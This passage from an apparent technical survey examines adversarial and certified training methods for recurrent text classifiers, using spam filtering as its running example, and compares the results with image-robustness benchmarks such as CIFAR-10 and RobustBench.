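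| Yahoo! Answers | Fast gradient projection | 17.0% | 68.5% | 10.5% | 63.5% |

These gains are far larger than those from one-off retraining on synonyms, and the retraining lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. With only 200 texts, each figure near 88% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, which is small compared with gains of 50 points or more.

Most of the improvement came from training on regenerated attacks. When Wang and colleagues dropped the third term of the loss, the AG's News LSTM still scored between 83% and 88% under the five attacks, and the BiLSTM between 86% and 89.5%. When they kept that term but dropped the loss on the altered copy, the LSTM scored between 24% and 66%, little better than with ordinary training.

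The retrained networks were also tested on stored attacks, which had been made against the ordinary networks. The AG's News LSTM classified 90.5% to 91.5% of these texts correctly, at most 3.5 points more than under the fresh attacks, so stored attacks would have given a nearly correct estimate of its robustness. This network had been trained on new attacks throughout, and the test attacks probably used much the same synonyms.

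### Training on blends of synonyms

Dong and colleagues' own method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), combines the speed of embedding perturbations with a list of real synonyms. It replaces the ball around a word with the convex hull of its synonyms, which is the set of all weighted averages of their embeddings. If word i has T options, including itself, with embeddings v_1 to v_T, the perturbed embedding is

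v̂_i = w_1 v_1 + … + w_T v_T, with every w_j ≥ 0 and w_1 + … + w_T = 1

For each batch of texts, the attack takes ten gradient steps on the weights to make the network's output differ as much as possible from its output for the original texts. In the toy filter, the hull for "prize" runs from 0.5 ("award") to 0.8 ("prize"), so the attack cannot reach the 0.31 that the embedding perturbation produced.

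Most points in the hull are still blends of words rather than real words, so ASCC adds a penalty that pushes the weights toward a single synonym. When Dong and colleagues trained a convolutional network without the penalty, its accuracy under the PWWS attack fell from 75.7% to 61.6%, so keeping the perturbations close to real words helps the network resist the attack.

The table shows their results for BiLSTMs on IMDB. They ran the attacks on 1,000 test reviews. "Single-gradient word swaps" is a word-level version of HotFlip's training.

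| Training method | Clean accuracy | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Ball around each embedding | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Single-gradient word swaps | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| ASCC | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

ASCC lowers clean accuracy by six points. That would be a lot for a spam filter, though sentiment is a harder task than spam. Dong and colleagues also tried adding random combinations of synonyms to the training data. A review has about 6¹⁰⁸ possible combinations on average, so random sampling rarely finds the harmful ones, and ASCC did 46 points better than this method under the genetic attack.

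Much of the robustness was in the embeddings. ASCC updates the vectors of all the synonyms as it trains. When Dong and colleagues froze these vectors and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way, it scored 73.4% under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM using standard GloVe vectors. ASCC's training had probably moved synonyms closer together, so swapping them changed little in the input to the recurrent layer.

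### Recent comparisons

Current work on this problem still includes recurrent networks. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) compares several defences for a BiLSTM under PWWS, the genetic attack and PSO, which takes its substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the three attacks.

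| Training method | IMDB, clean | IMDB, lowest under attack | Yahoo! Answers, clean | Yahoo! Answers, lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.2% | 74.7% | 6.5% |
| Fast gradient projection | 85.1% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 60.3% |
| ASCC | 84.3% | 74.2% | 70.7% | 61.7% |
| Penalty on sensitivity | 89.6% | 76.8% | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The two kinds of adversarial training perform similarly, with ASCC slightly more robust and slightly less accurate on unaltered text. Bouri and Saoud's own method, in the last row, does better than both under attack without generating any attacks. It penalises an upper bound on how much a change in the input can change the output. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) extend this approach, again for LSTMs and convolutional networks, and still describe adversarial training as significantly slower than ordinary training.

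### The cost of searching again

Wang and colleagues timed each attack on 200 AG's News articles. The last column shows their LSTM times scaled up to the 120,000 training articles, assuming each attack runs at the same rate.

| Attack | Time for 200 articles | Time for one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient projection | 29 seconds | 5 hours |
| Greedy search | 11 minutes | 4.5 days |
| Gradient signs, synonyms only | 28 minutes | 12 days |
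| PWWS | 7.8 hours | 196 days |
| Improved genetic | 13 hours | 327 days |

Earlier studies attacked a sample once and stopped because attacks take this long. They take longer on recurrent networks, which process words in order. Even the fast attack took 29 seconds on the LSTM, compared with 8 on a convolutional network. PWWS took almost eight hours on the LSTM and only two minutes on the convolutional network, a gap so large that the software was probably part of the cause. ASCC avoids searching among words during training, and Dong and colleagues trained their BiLSTM in only about two hours on one graphics card.

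Another way to save time is to search less often. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) proposes A2T, which generates new attacks once per epoch and stops when it has enough for 20% of the training set. It uses one gradient to rank the words, then replaces them in that order with synonyms. A small language model checks that the altered text keeps a similar meaning. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler, a similar attack that queries the classifier about each word. Raising the share of attacked reviews above 20% didn't make the classifier more robust.

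Yoo and Qi tested A2T only on the transformers BERT and RoBERTa, so its savings may differ on an LSTM. BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB rose from 94.0% to 94.5%. The next table shows how often fresh attacks succeeded against BERT before and after retraining. The last column gives the retrained network's accuracy on 1,000 stored examples that had all fooled the original network.

| Attack | Source of new words | Success before | Success after | Accuracy on stored examples |
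|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | Adjusted embeddings | 42.9% | 12.7% | 94.6% |
| TextFooler | Adjusted embeddings | 85.0% | 66.0% | 94.0% |
| BAE | Language model | 60.5% | 46.7% | 78.4% |
| PWWS | WordNet, a dictionary database | 87.5% | 70.9% | 89.1% |
| PSO | HowNet | 43.8% | 16.5% | 87.0% |

Results on stored attacks can be misleading. In the TextFooler row, the retrained network correctly classified 94% of the old TextFooler examples, but a fresh TextFooler attack still succeeded two times out of three. Wang and colleagues saw a much smaller difference. A2T searched for attacks less often and trained under stricter rules about meaning than TextFooler follows, so TextFooler could use edits that the network had not seen.

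### What the synonym list decides

Every method that trains on word substitutions needs a list of allowed replacements or a rule for producing them. The network learns to ignore only the substitutions that the list or rule allows. If a filter's list links "free" to "gratis" and "complimentary", the filter can learn to treat the three alike, but its training doesn't cover "no charge" or "on the house".

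Many of the best results come from tests that use the same synonym list as the training. Dong and colleagues took their list from the genetic attack they later tested against. Four of the five attacks on Wang and colleagues' retrained AG's News LSTM left it at exactly 88.0% accuracy, perhaps because those attacks drew on much the same words. Bouri and Saoud criticise certified defences in particular for assuming access to the attacker's synonyms, since attackers can choose any words.

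The A2T results give a better idea of what happens outside the list. On IMDB, retraining cut the success rate of A2T's own attack by 70% and that of PSO by 62%, but that of PWWS, which uses WordNet, by only 19%. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the cuts were 71% for A2T's own attack, 3% for PSO and 1% for PWWS.

Yoo and Qi also trained BERT on replacements suggested by a language model instead of synonyms from embeddings. The success rate of the attack that uses the same kind of replacement fell from 76.6% to 48.3% on IMDB, while TextFooler's rose from 85.0% to 88.2%. They point out that a language model picks words that fit the sentence but may change its meaning, so some of the training examples probably had the wrong label.

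ASCC's results on BERT also vary widely between tests. Dong and colleagues report 70.2% accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack, while Bouri and Saoud report 19.4% under TextFooler. The attacks use different sets of replacement words, and the classifiers must also differ, since their clean accuracies were 77.5% and 87.8%.

For a spam filter, the more serious gap is that these lists contain only whole words. None of the tests above tried misspellings on these synonym-trained networks. Dong and colleagues leave character edits to spelling and grammar checkers. Their networks would receive a misspelling such as "frree" as the unknown token, which synonym training never substituted for "free". Bouri and Saoud note that their method doesn't handle edits that change the length of a text, such as deleting words. Adding a paragraph of harmless text, one of the oldest spam tricks, also changes the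 length, and synonym lists don't cover it.

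## Mathematical guarantees for recurrent text classifiers

A failed attack shows only that one search found no edit that changes the label. Wang and colleagues' retrained LSTM kept 88% accuracy under four attacks, but a better search might still have found more errors. A certificate is a proof that no edit in a stated perturbation set changes the label. Certified accuracy is the share of messages that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate.

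Accuracy on the worst edits allowed is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy can be an underestimate because a proof can fail on a message that is in fact safe.

A text can be edited in too many ways to check each one. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word of a film review to change only to one of a few synonyms, and the median review still had 10³¹ permitted versions. A mathematical guarantee therefore has to cover many versions in a single calculation.

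### Interval bound propagation by hand

Interval bound propagation starts from the lowest and highest values each input can take and computes lower and upper bounds for every later number in the network. The earlier toy filter has w = 0.5, u = 1, b = 0, v = 4 and c = −2, and the message "free prize" has embeddings 1.0 and 0.8. In this example, the spammer may replace "free" with any word whose embedding lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

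1. The first state is tanh(x_1). Because tanh always increases, its limits come from the limits of x_1, so h_1 lies between tanh(0.8) = 0.664 and tanh(1.2) = 0.834.
2. The second state is tanh(0.5 h_1 + 0.8). The sum in brackets lies between 1.132 and 1.217, so h_2 lies between 0.812 and 0.839.
3. The output is σ(4 h_2 − 2), which lies between 0.777 and 0.795.

The whole interval is above the threshold of 0.5, so none of these replacements gets the message past the filter. The proof doesn't depend on how many such words there are. For "free claim", the same calculation gives an interval from 0.487 to 0.549, which includes the threshold, so there is no certificate.

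A negative weight would swap the two limits, since the lowest input then gives the highest output. For real embeddings with hundreds of coordinates, Jia and colleagues take the lowest and highest value of each coordinate across a word's synonyms. The resulting box contains all the synonyms, but also many points that match no word.

### Why the intervals widen

In the toy filter, the uncertainty about "free" shrank from a width of 0.4 to 0.17 and then to 0.03. In a real message, every word may change, so each step adds new uncertainty. The method also treats the numbers in the state as if they varied independently, and the resulting error builds up.

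Suppose the state has two numbers, a and b, each between −0.1 and 0.1, and each step replaces them with

a' = 0.6a − 0.6b and b' = 0.6a + 0.6b

(leaving out tanh and any new words). Interval arithmetic puts both new numbers between −0.12 and 0.12, and after another step between −0.144 and 0.144. But substituting the first step into the second gives a'' = −0.72b, which stays between −0.072 and 0.072. The terms in a cancel, but interval arithmetic misses this because it doesn't track how the two numbers are related. After ten steps the interval runs from −0.62 to 0.62, while the true range is −0.019 to 0.019. The interval is 32 times too wide, even though real perturbations shrink in this network.

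An LSTM also multiplies gate values by cell values. To multiply two intervals, Jia and colleagues compute the four products of their endpoints and keep the smallest and largest. Suppose a message has only two possible versions. One gives a forget gate of 0.75 and an old cell value of 1.2, and the other gives 0.9 and 1.0. The product is 0.9 in both cases, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.75 to 1.08 because it also pairs the low gate value with the low cell value and the high gate value with the high cell value. An LSTM computes three such products at every step for each number in its state.

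*STR-Cert* (2024) found this build-up in systems that read words in photographs. As the permitted perturbation grew, the share of certified samples fell faster for systems that predict letters with an LSTM than for a transformer that predicts them all at once.

### Training on the bound

Jia and colleagues trained networks to keep these intervals narrow. They took their synonym sets, with up to eight replacements per word, from the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. They built each list from the original review, so that repeated swaps couldn't drift from its meaning. A language model removed implausible replacements at test time, but training covered all the synonyms.

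Giving all synonyms the same embedding would be simpler, but it fails because chains of synonyms can link words with opposite meanings. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 would share one embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The training loss combines two terms:

(1 − κ) L(x) + κ L_max(x)

L(x) is the ordinary loss on the review, and L_max(x) is the loss at the worst end of the output interval. For "free prize", these are 0.24 and 0.25. The weight κ rose to 0.8 for film reviews. Adversarial retraining uses edits that an attack has found, and their loss may be lower than the true maximum. L_max is never lower than the true maximum, so reducing it lowers the limit on the loss for every permitted edit, including those no search would find.

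During training, Jia and colleagues started with tiny boxes and enlarged them gradually. With full-sized boxes from the start, the certified accuracy of their LSTM on development data fell from 62.5% to 43.7%. They also trained an extra layer that transforms each word's vector before the box is drawn, so that the box fits the synonyms more tightly. Without this layer, their convolutional network (CNN) never got above 52.2%.

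They compared this method with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds four randomly edited copies of each review. They tested three networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews: a bag-of-words model that averages word vectors, a CNN, and a BiLSTM that averages its states.

| Network | Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Ordinary | 9.6% | 0.8% |
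| Bag of words | Augmentation | 34.6% | 3.5% |
| Bag of words | Certified | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| CNN | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| CNN | Augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| CNN | Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| BiLSTM | Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| BiLSTM | Augmentation | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| BiLSTM | Certified | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The paper's headline figures of 8%, 35% and 75% are for the CNN. The BiLSTM did worst of the three models after certified training, about six points below a model that ignores word order. Jia and colleagues suggest that its long chain of calculations amplifies any looseness in the bounds. Its accuracy on the worst permitted edits is still guaranteed to be between 63.0% and 64.7% on these reviews, whereas the range for the BiLSTM trained with augmentation is 0% to 33%.

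The method can work even on long chains. In a synthetic test, an LSTM had to report whether the first and last words of a sequence matched, while an attacker could replace every word in between. After certified training, the LSTM was provably correct on all 1,000 test sequences, though these had at most ten words.

Certified training lowered the CNN's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. Jia and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for the BiLSTM. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews, however, took only five seconds with the CNN, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

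Jia and colleagues left out adversarial training because searching for attacks at every training step was too slow in 2019. Dong and colleagues' later method, which trains on blends of synonyms, brought a BiLSTM to 79.0% accuracy under the genetic attack. The two studies use different rules and networks, but the 14-point gap between them suggests that requiring a proof of robustness lowers a recurrent network's accuracy somewhat, compared with relying on attacks alone.

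### Tighter bounds for recurrent units

Linear bounds can recover some of the lost information. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) bounds each tanh with two straight lines, one above the curve and one below it over the range its input can reach, and bounds the gate products of an LSTM with planes. Working backwards from the output, it substitutes these bounds until the output's limits are linear functions of the inputs, and therefore easy to maximise. A binary search then finds the largest perturbation radius for which the bounds guarantee that the correct class still scores highest.

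The tests used networks with 32 hidden units on images of handwritten digits, cut into 4, 7 or 14 strips that the network read in order. The table compares the average certified radius (the largest change per pixel proved harmless) with the average change an attack needed.

| Steps | Plain network, certified | Plain network, attack | LSTM, certified | LSTM, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.256 | 0.0202 | 0.255 |
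| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.242 | 0.0165 | 0.264 |
| 14 | 0.0083 | 0.289 | 0.0099 | 0.315 |

With more steps, the LSTM took a slightly larger change to fool, but its certified radius, the size of change it is proven to withstand, halved. Most of that decline probably comes from weaker proofs. At 14 steps, far fewer than a 190-word email has, the attack needed a change 32 times the certified radius, and it is unknown whether changes between those two sizes can fool the model.

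*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses zonotopes, which describe each uncertain number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms. In the two-number example, a is written as 0.1e_1 and b as 0.1e_2, with e_1 and e_2 between −1 and 1. After two steps, e_1 cancels out of a'', leaving −0.072e_2, which gives the exact range. Sums preserve the correlations between numbers, though curved functions and products still need approximation.

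They also bounded each gate product as a single function instead of multiplying two separate ranges. On handwritten digits, this raised an LSTM's average certified radius by 42% with one step (from 0.0132 to 0.0187) and by 81% with seven (from 0.0031 to 0.0056). The larger percentage gain at seven steps is good evidence that multiplying separate ranges reduces the certified radius by a larger proportion in longer sequences.

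Three of the tasks used text: film reviews, toxic comments and malicious web addresses. The certificates cover noise added to the embedding of any one word or, for web addresses, any one character. All the networks had 32 hidden units.

| Task | Plain network, POPQORN | Plain network, Cert-RNN | LSTM, Cert-RNN | LSTM running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.0091 | 0.0207 | 0.0080 | 41 hours |
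| Toxic comments | 0.0190 | 0.0332 | 0.0117 | 65 hours |
| Malicious addresses | 0.0282 | 0.0361 | 0.0097 | 164 hours |

POPQORN was too slow for these LSTMs, taking more than 24 hours on a single word. Cert-RNN's running times seem to be for 1,000 examples, which averaged about 22 words for film reviews, 34 words for comments and 48 characters for addresses. Du and colleagues could run both methods on LSTMs for the digits. There, Cert-RNN was 11 to 21 times faster, but its radii were only 2% to 29% larger.

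These radii are too small to cover replacing one word with another. Du and colleagues gave each word without a ready-made vector a random vector of 100 numbers between −0.1 and 0.1. Two such vectors differ by about 0.07 per coordinate on average, but the certificate for toxic comments covers changes of at most 0.0117 in each coordinate, so the region it covers almost certainly contains no other word. Du and colleagues leave word substitution to later work. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) addresses attacks that perturb several steps of the input at once.

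### What retraining does to a certificate

Du and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training enlarges the certified radius. They trained plain recurrent networks on embeddings perturbed by one or several gradient steps, and compared them with networks trained on interval bounds. For toxic comments, the average radius was 0.0205 with no defence, 0.0258 with one-step training, 0.0238 with several steps and 0.0416 with interval training.

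Adversarial training therefore raised the provable radius by 16% to 26%, and interval training doubled it. The doubling is less certain, because another table in the paper gives radii of 0.0332 with no defence and 0.0428 with interval training on the same task, a gain of only 29%.

Du and colleagues take the small gains as a sign that adversarial training is insufficient. That may be too harsh, because a certified radius can be small either because the network is fragile or because the proof is loose. Interval training, unlike adversarial training, favors networks whose robustness is easy to prove. The results show that retraining on attacks adds little robustness that this method can prove, but the gain against real attacks could still be much larger.

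### Repeated and missing words

Methods that put boxes around synonyms apply only when edits keep the message's length the same. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) removes that restriction. The user specifies the permitted edits in a small language for string transformations, such as replacing a word with a synonym or repeating a word. The method then carries sets of possible inputs through the LSTM step by step, so it doesn't have to list the edited messages.

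A simplified version works on the toy filter. The spammer may repeat any one word of "claim free prize", and we group the possible states by how many repeats the message has used so far.

| Words of the original read | State, no repeat yet | State, one repeat used |
|---|---|---|
| claim | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| claim free | 0.80 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| claim free prize | 0.83 | 0.84 to 0.85 |

The range in the middle row covers both "claim claim free" and "claim free free". The rest of the calculation uses only that range, regardless of which word the spammer repeated. The final states give a spam probability of at least 0.79, so the filter still blocks every version. The same method covers deletions, since skipping a word leaves the state unchanged and uses one edit.

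The saving is large for longer texts. Repeating five words of a 190-word email gives about two billion versions, but the table would need only six sets of states per word. The sets still widen as they pass through the network, and merging different versions into one range widens them further. Zhang and colleagues report that their method certified a high share of texts and that their trained models resisted combinations of edits better than models trained with existing techniques.

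### Certificates from random deletion

A different approach ignores the inside of the network. *RS-Del* (2023) classifies many randomly shortened copies of a sequence and uses the share of votes for each class. Each token disappears with probability p, independently of the others. Let μ be the probability that the base classifier labels a shortened copy of the original message as spam, and μ' the same probability for a message with r edits. Then

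μ' ≥ μ − 1 + p^r

To see why, suppose the spammer replaces r words. With probability p^r, the deletions remove all of them, and the remaining text could equally have come from the original message. Only the other cases, with total probability 1 − p^r, can change the vote. The bound also holds for any combination of r insertions, deletions and replacements. The proof works for any base classifier, including LSTMs and transformers, so gates and long recurrent chains do not weaken it.

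The drawback is that the classifier has to work from fragments. The next table assumes a 190-word email and the best possible case, in which the base classifier labels every fragment as spam and the filter blocks an email when a majority of its fragments are labeled spam.

| Share of words deleted | Words left on average | Edits the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95 | 0 |
| 90% | 19 | 6 |
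| 95% | 9.5 | 13 |
| 98% | 3.8 | 34 |
| 99% | 1.9 | 68 |

Nobody can compute μ exactly, so *CERT-ED* (2024), which extends the method to more than two classes, estimates it by sampling. If the filter labels all 1,000 random fragments of a message as spam, μ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee then holds with the same confidence, and the filter has to run 1,000 times per message.

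*RS-Del* also lets each class have its own decision threshold, which suits spam filtering because only spammers edit their messages to evade the filter. If the filter blocked a message whenever 20% of the fragments looked like spam, deleting 90% of the words would extend the guarantee to 15 edits instead of 6. The filter would presumably also block more legitimate mail.

Related methods replace words at random instead of deleting them. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) used its own smoothing method to certify 76.45% of IMDB reviews against word substitutions. Interval bounds were too loose to use on BERT. SAFER, an earlier method based on random synonyms, gained some robustness, but its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% because its replacements link many unrelated words through chains of synonyms. Jia and colleagues had also encountered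 these chains.

Recent work, including *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), has focused on edit distance. *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the deletion rate vary between inputs. This makes sense for emails and text messages, because deleting 98% of the words leaves about four in a 190-word email but usually none in a 20-word text message. The sensitivity penalty that Bouri and colleagues applied to LSTMs in 2026 also lowers a bound, but lowering it does not by itself certify any given message.

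### What a spam certificate would need

Jia, Ko, Du and their respective colleagues certified recurrent networks, but none of these was a spam filter. The closest were Du and colleagues' detectors of toxic comments and malicious addresses, whose certificates cover noise in one embedding. Older provable defences exist for simpler spam filters. Jia and colleagues cite work from 2006 on linear classifiers that withstand the deletion of features.

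A useful certificate would have to cover messages of about 190 words, the average in the Enron corpus, or the 350 positions that Hotoğlu and colleagues' filter reads. It would also have to cover as many edits as real attacks make. Gao and colleagues misspelled up to 30 words per email, and random deletion could certify a message against that many edits only if the classifier could recognise spam from about four randomly chosen words. Short text messages look more promising because a spammer may be able to edit only three words of a 20-word message before the offer becomes hard to read. Certifying the message against those three edits would still require deleting about 80% of its words, which also leaves four.

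Misspellings might suit interval methods better than synonyms. Because every misspelling of "free" becomes the same unknown token, the box around "free" has to hold only one extra vector. The certificate would still need a limit on the number of misspelled words, since a message of only unknown tokens contains nothing the filter can use. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting all words outside their vocabulary before classification. In a spam filter, that would let a spammer remove any incriminating word by misspelling it.

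Training a network for certificates strongly favors reliance on words that have no listed substitutes, because these words can't change within the perturbation set and so make proofs easy. A spam filter trained this way might learn to depend on brand names or rare product terms, which a spammer could leave out.

A certified figure for spam recall, like any other, would need a false positive rate reported with it. The oldest trick, padding spam with harmless words, remains hard to rule out. Adding a paragraph of 100 such words counts as 100 edits, and certifying against that many by random deletion would leave the classifier, on average, fewer than two words of the original email.

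## How the gains on text compare with those on images

Researchers have tested adversarial retraining more consistently on images than on text, because most image studies use the same limit on the attacker and the same set of attacks. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

### The image benchmark

The attacker may change every colour value in a photograph, but only slightly. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the usual limit is 8 in either direction, written 8/255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, searched inside this limit with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

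x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α sgn(g))

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the photograph x_t, and α is the step size. The sign of g shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The projection Π moves any value that has passed the limit back to the limit. With steps of 2, a value of 100 could rise to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and would then stay at 108.

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide convolutional network on photographs altered by a seven-step attack, which they reran against the current network throughout training. The resulting network classified 45.8% of photographs correctly under a 20-step attack. It classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

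That result is now dated. Researchers today test with AutoAttack, a suite of four strong attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench records the scores. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% under attack, again with a limit of 8/255, and 95.76% on clean images, using a transformer with 302 million parameters. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed 186 networks from the leaderboard. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 scored 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered photographs.

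*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports the 75.28%. It takes a convolutional network that scored 73.71% after adversarial training and adds an operation that replaces internal values close to their average with that average. The network has roughly 365 million parameters, judging from the sizes of shallower versions. The operation also blocks gradients near the average, so part of the small gain could come from hindering attacks that use gradients.

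Accuracy under attack has therefore risen by about 29 points since 2017, even though the test is now harder. Better training methods explain only part of this. A smaller transformer trained by Wu and colleagues scored 56.9% under a 40-step attack when it learned from the original photographs alone, and 73.8% when nine-tenths of its training images came from an image generator. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) argues that the leaderboard's entries differ so much in architecture, training budget and synthetic data that it is hard to tell what the training algorithm contributed.

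### The size of the search

The most common explanation for why text is difficult is that the attacker has to choose among separate words. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calls optimisation over discrete tokens a central difficulty. If 20 words in a message each have 8 substitutes, each word has 9 options, counting the original, and the message has 9²⁰ (about 1.2 × 10¹⁹) possible versions. A filter that checked a million versions per second would need about 385,000 years to check them all.

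Photographs have far more possible versions than texts, so the number of versions can't be the whole explanation. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Each value can take up to 17 levels within the limit, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions. The search is easier on photographs because neighbouring levels have similar effects, so the gradient remains useful from one step to the next.

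Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. For each image, the searches ended at points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. One run therefore gives a good idea of what other gradient attacks would find, though it can't rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss.

Different attacks on text give less consistent results than attacks on images, at least on networks with ordinary training. Lei and colleagues found that the best of three word-replacement methods fooled the same spam filter 13 times as often as the worst. But Wang and colleagues' retrained news classifier scored the same under four attacks, and for one BiLSTM with certified training, the proven accuracy was only slightly below the accuracy under attack. The huge number of possible word combinations seems manageable when the synonym list is fixed and the network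 is suitably trained.

Image attacks have the same difficulty when they must choose where to make a few large changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks that change a limited number of pixels. When attackers could change 20 pixels, the network's accuracy was about 75% under some attacks and about 35% under others. Testing with only the weaker attacks would have overestimated its robustness by about 40 percentage points.

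*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends reporting every failed text attack together with its search procedure. The same advice would apply to image attacks that choose which pixels to change.

### Points between words

A second explanation applies to training methods that perturb embeddings. On images, a perturbed training example is almost the same as one an attacker can submit, because rounding a colour value of 103.4 to 103 hardly changes the image. On text, an attacker has to submit actual words, and rounding a perturbed embedding to the nearest word can remove the perturbation entirely.

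*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) replaced each perturbed embedding with the most similar token in the vocabulary. The perturbations had changed the embeddings substantially, but the recovered tokens were the same as the originals. Training on such perturbations mostly covers the area immediately around each word, while an attacker substitutes a different word.

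This explanation fits the weak results that Dong and colleagues got from perturbing a BiLSTM's embeddings, but there is also evidence against it. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) compared defences against word substitution under the same rules, and the best was FreeLB++, which perturbs embeddings. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), FreeLB++ searches a wider region than its predecessor and takes more steps. Its perturbations may therefore reach some of the synonyms that smaller ones miss. FreeLB++ is based on a method for transformer language models, so it is uncertain how well it would work on an LSTM.

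*Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022) applies text-style adversarial training to images. A separate network converts each image into discrete "visual words", which the attack then changes. Classifiers trained this way set records on ImageNet-C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs, and on Stylized-ImageNet, which contains images with altered textures. Neither dataset involves an adversary, so these results are only indirect evidence about attacks. But they suggest that discrete changes can make good training examples, and that the problem for text is the mismatch between the perturbations used in training and the edits made in the attack.

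### Measuring a change of meaning

Limits on the attacker are meant to ensure that the original label still applies. Researchers have no agreed limit for text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) lists several rules that they use instead. Some allow a replacement only if its embedding is close to the original's. Others protect short words and the first and last letters of longer ones, or forbid edits that create a new English word. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) argues that tests on text must also check whether the edited version keeps its meaning, reads fluently and uses valid changes.

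Limiting pixel changes doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its meaning either. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked people to label photographs that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked photographs no longer fit their original label. One altered photograph of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the people who saw it. A network that labeled images as people do would therefore score only about 90% on the benchmark.

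Text attacks have sometimes done better in this respect. Ebrahimi and colleagues' character swaps lowered human accuracy by less than two percentage points. Image researchers, however, have agreed on the same imperfect limit for years, so they can compare a network from 2017 with one from 2025.

The choice of limit strongly affects the score. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for a small network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With ten-step adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 23.8% at a limit of 8/255, 10.9% at 16/255 and 4.1% at 32/255. Text studies differ just as much in the changes they allow, but their rules don't lie on a single scale, so we can't use them to work out how much harder one test is than another.

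### Switching to another kind of edit

Training a text classifier against one kind of edit often does little to protect it against others. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) criticizes methods that give synonyms similar embeddings because they fail when the attacker edits characters or whole sentences.

Image networks also lose accuracy when attacks go beyond those they trained against. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that limit. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had trained against changes with a small Euclidean length. When attacks could change any 20 pixels by any amount, the strongest left its accuracy below 10%. What appears to be the same network scores about 84% on the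 leaderboard against the kind of attack used in its training.

Other robust networks lose less, but still a lot. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points across ten of them, presumably the further loss when an attacker can choose the most damaging kind of limit on changes to the input.

The leaderboard has a separate table for each kind of limit, so its scores don't include this loss. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but the apparent advantage of images comes partly from the narrower test. A spam filter doesn't have this protection, because spammers can use more than one kind of edit.

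### A recurrent network without words

The image networks compared so far differ from the text classifiers in two ways, since they are not recurrent and their inputs are not words. Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2019) help to separate these differences in *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs*. They trained a three-layer LSTM, with 512 units per layer, to detect attacks on computer networks. It reads a connection one packet at a time, using features such as packet length, direction and the time since the previous packet. It correctly classified 99.7% of connections in one dataset and 98.3% in the other.

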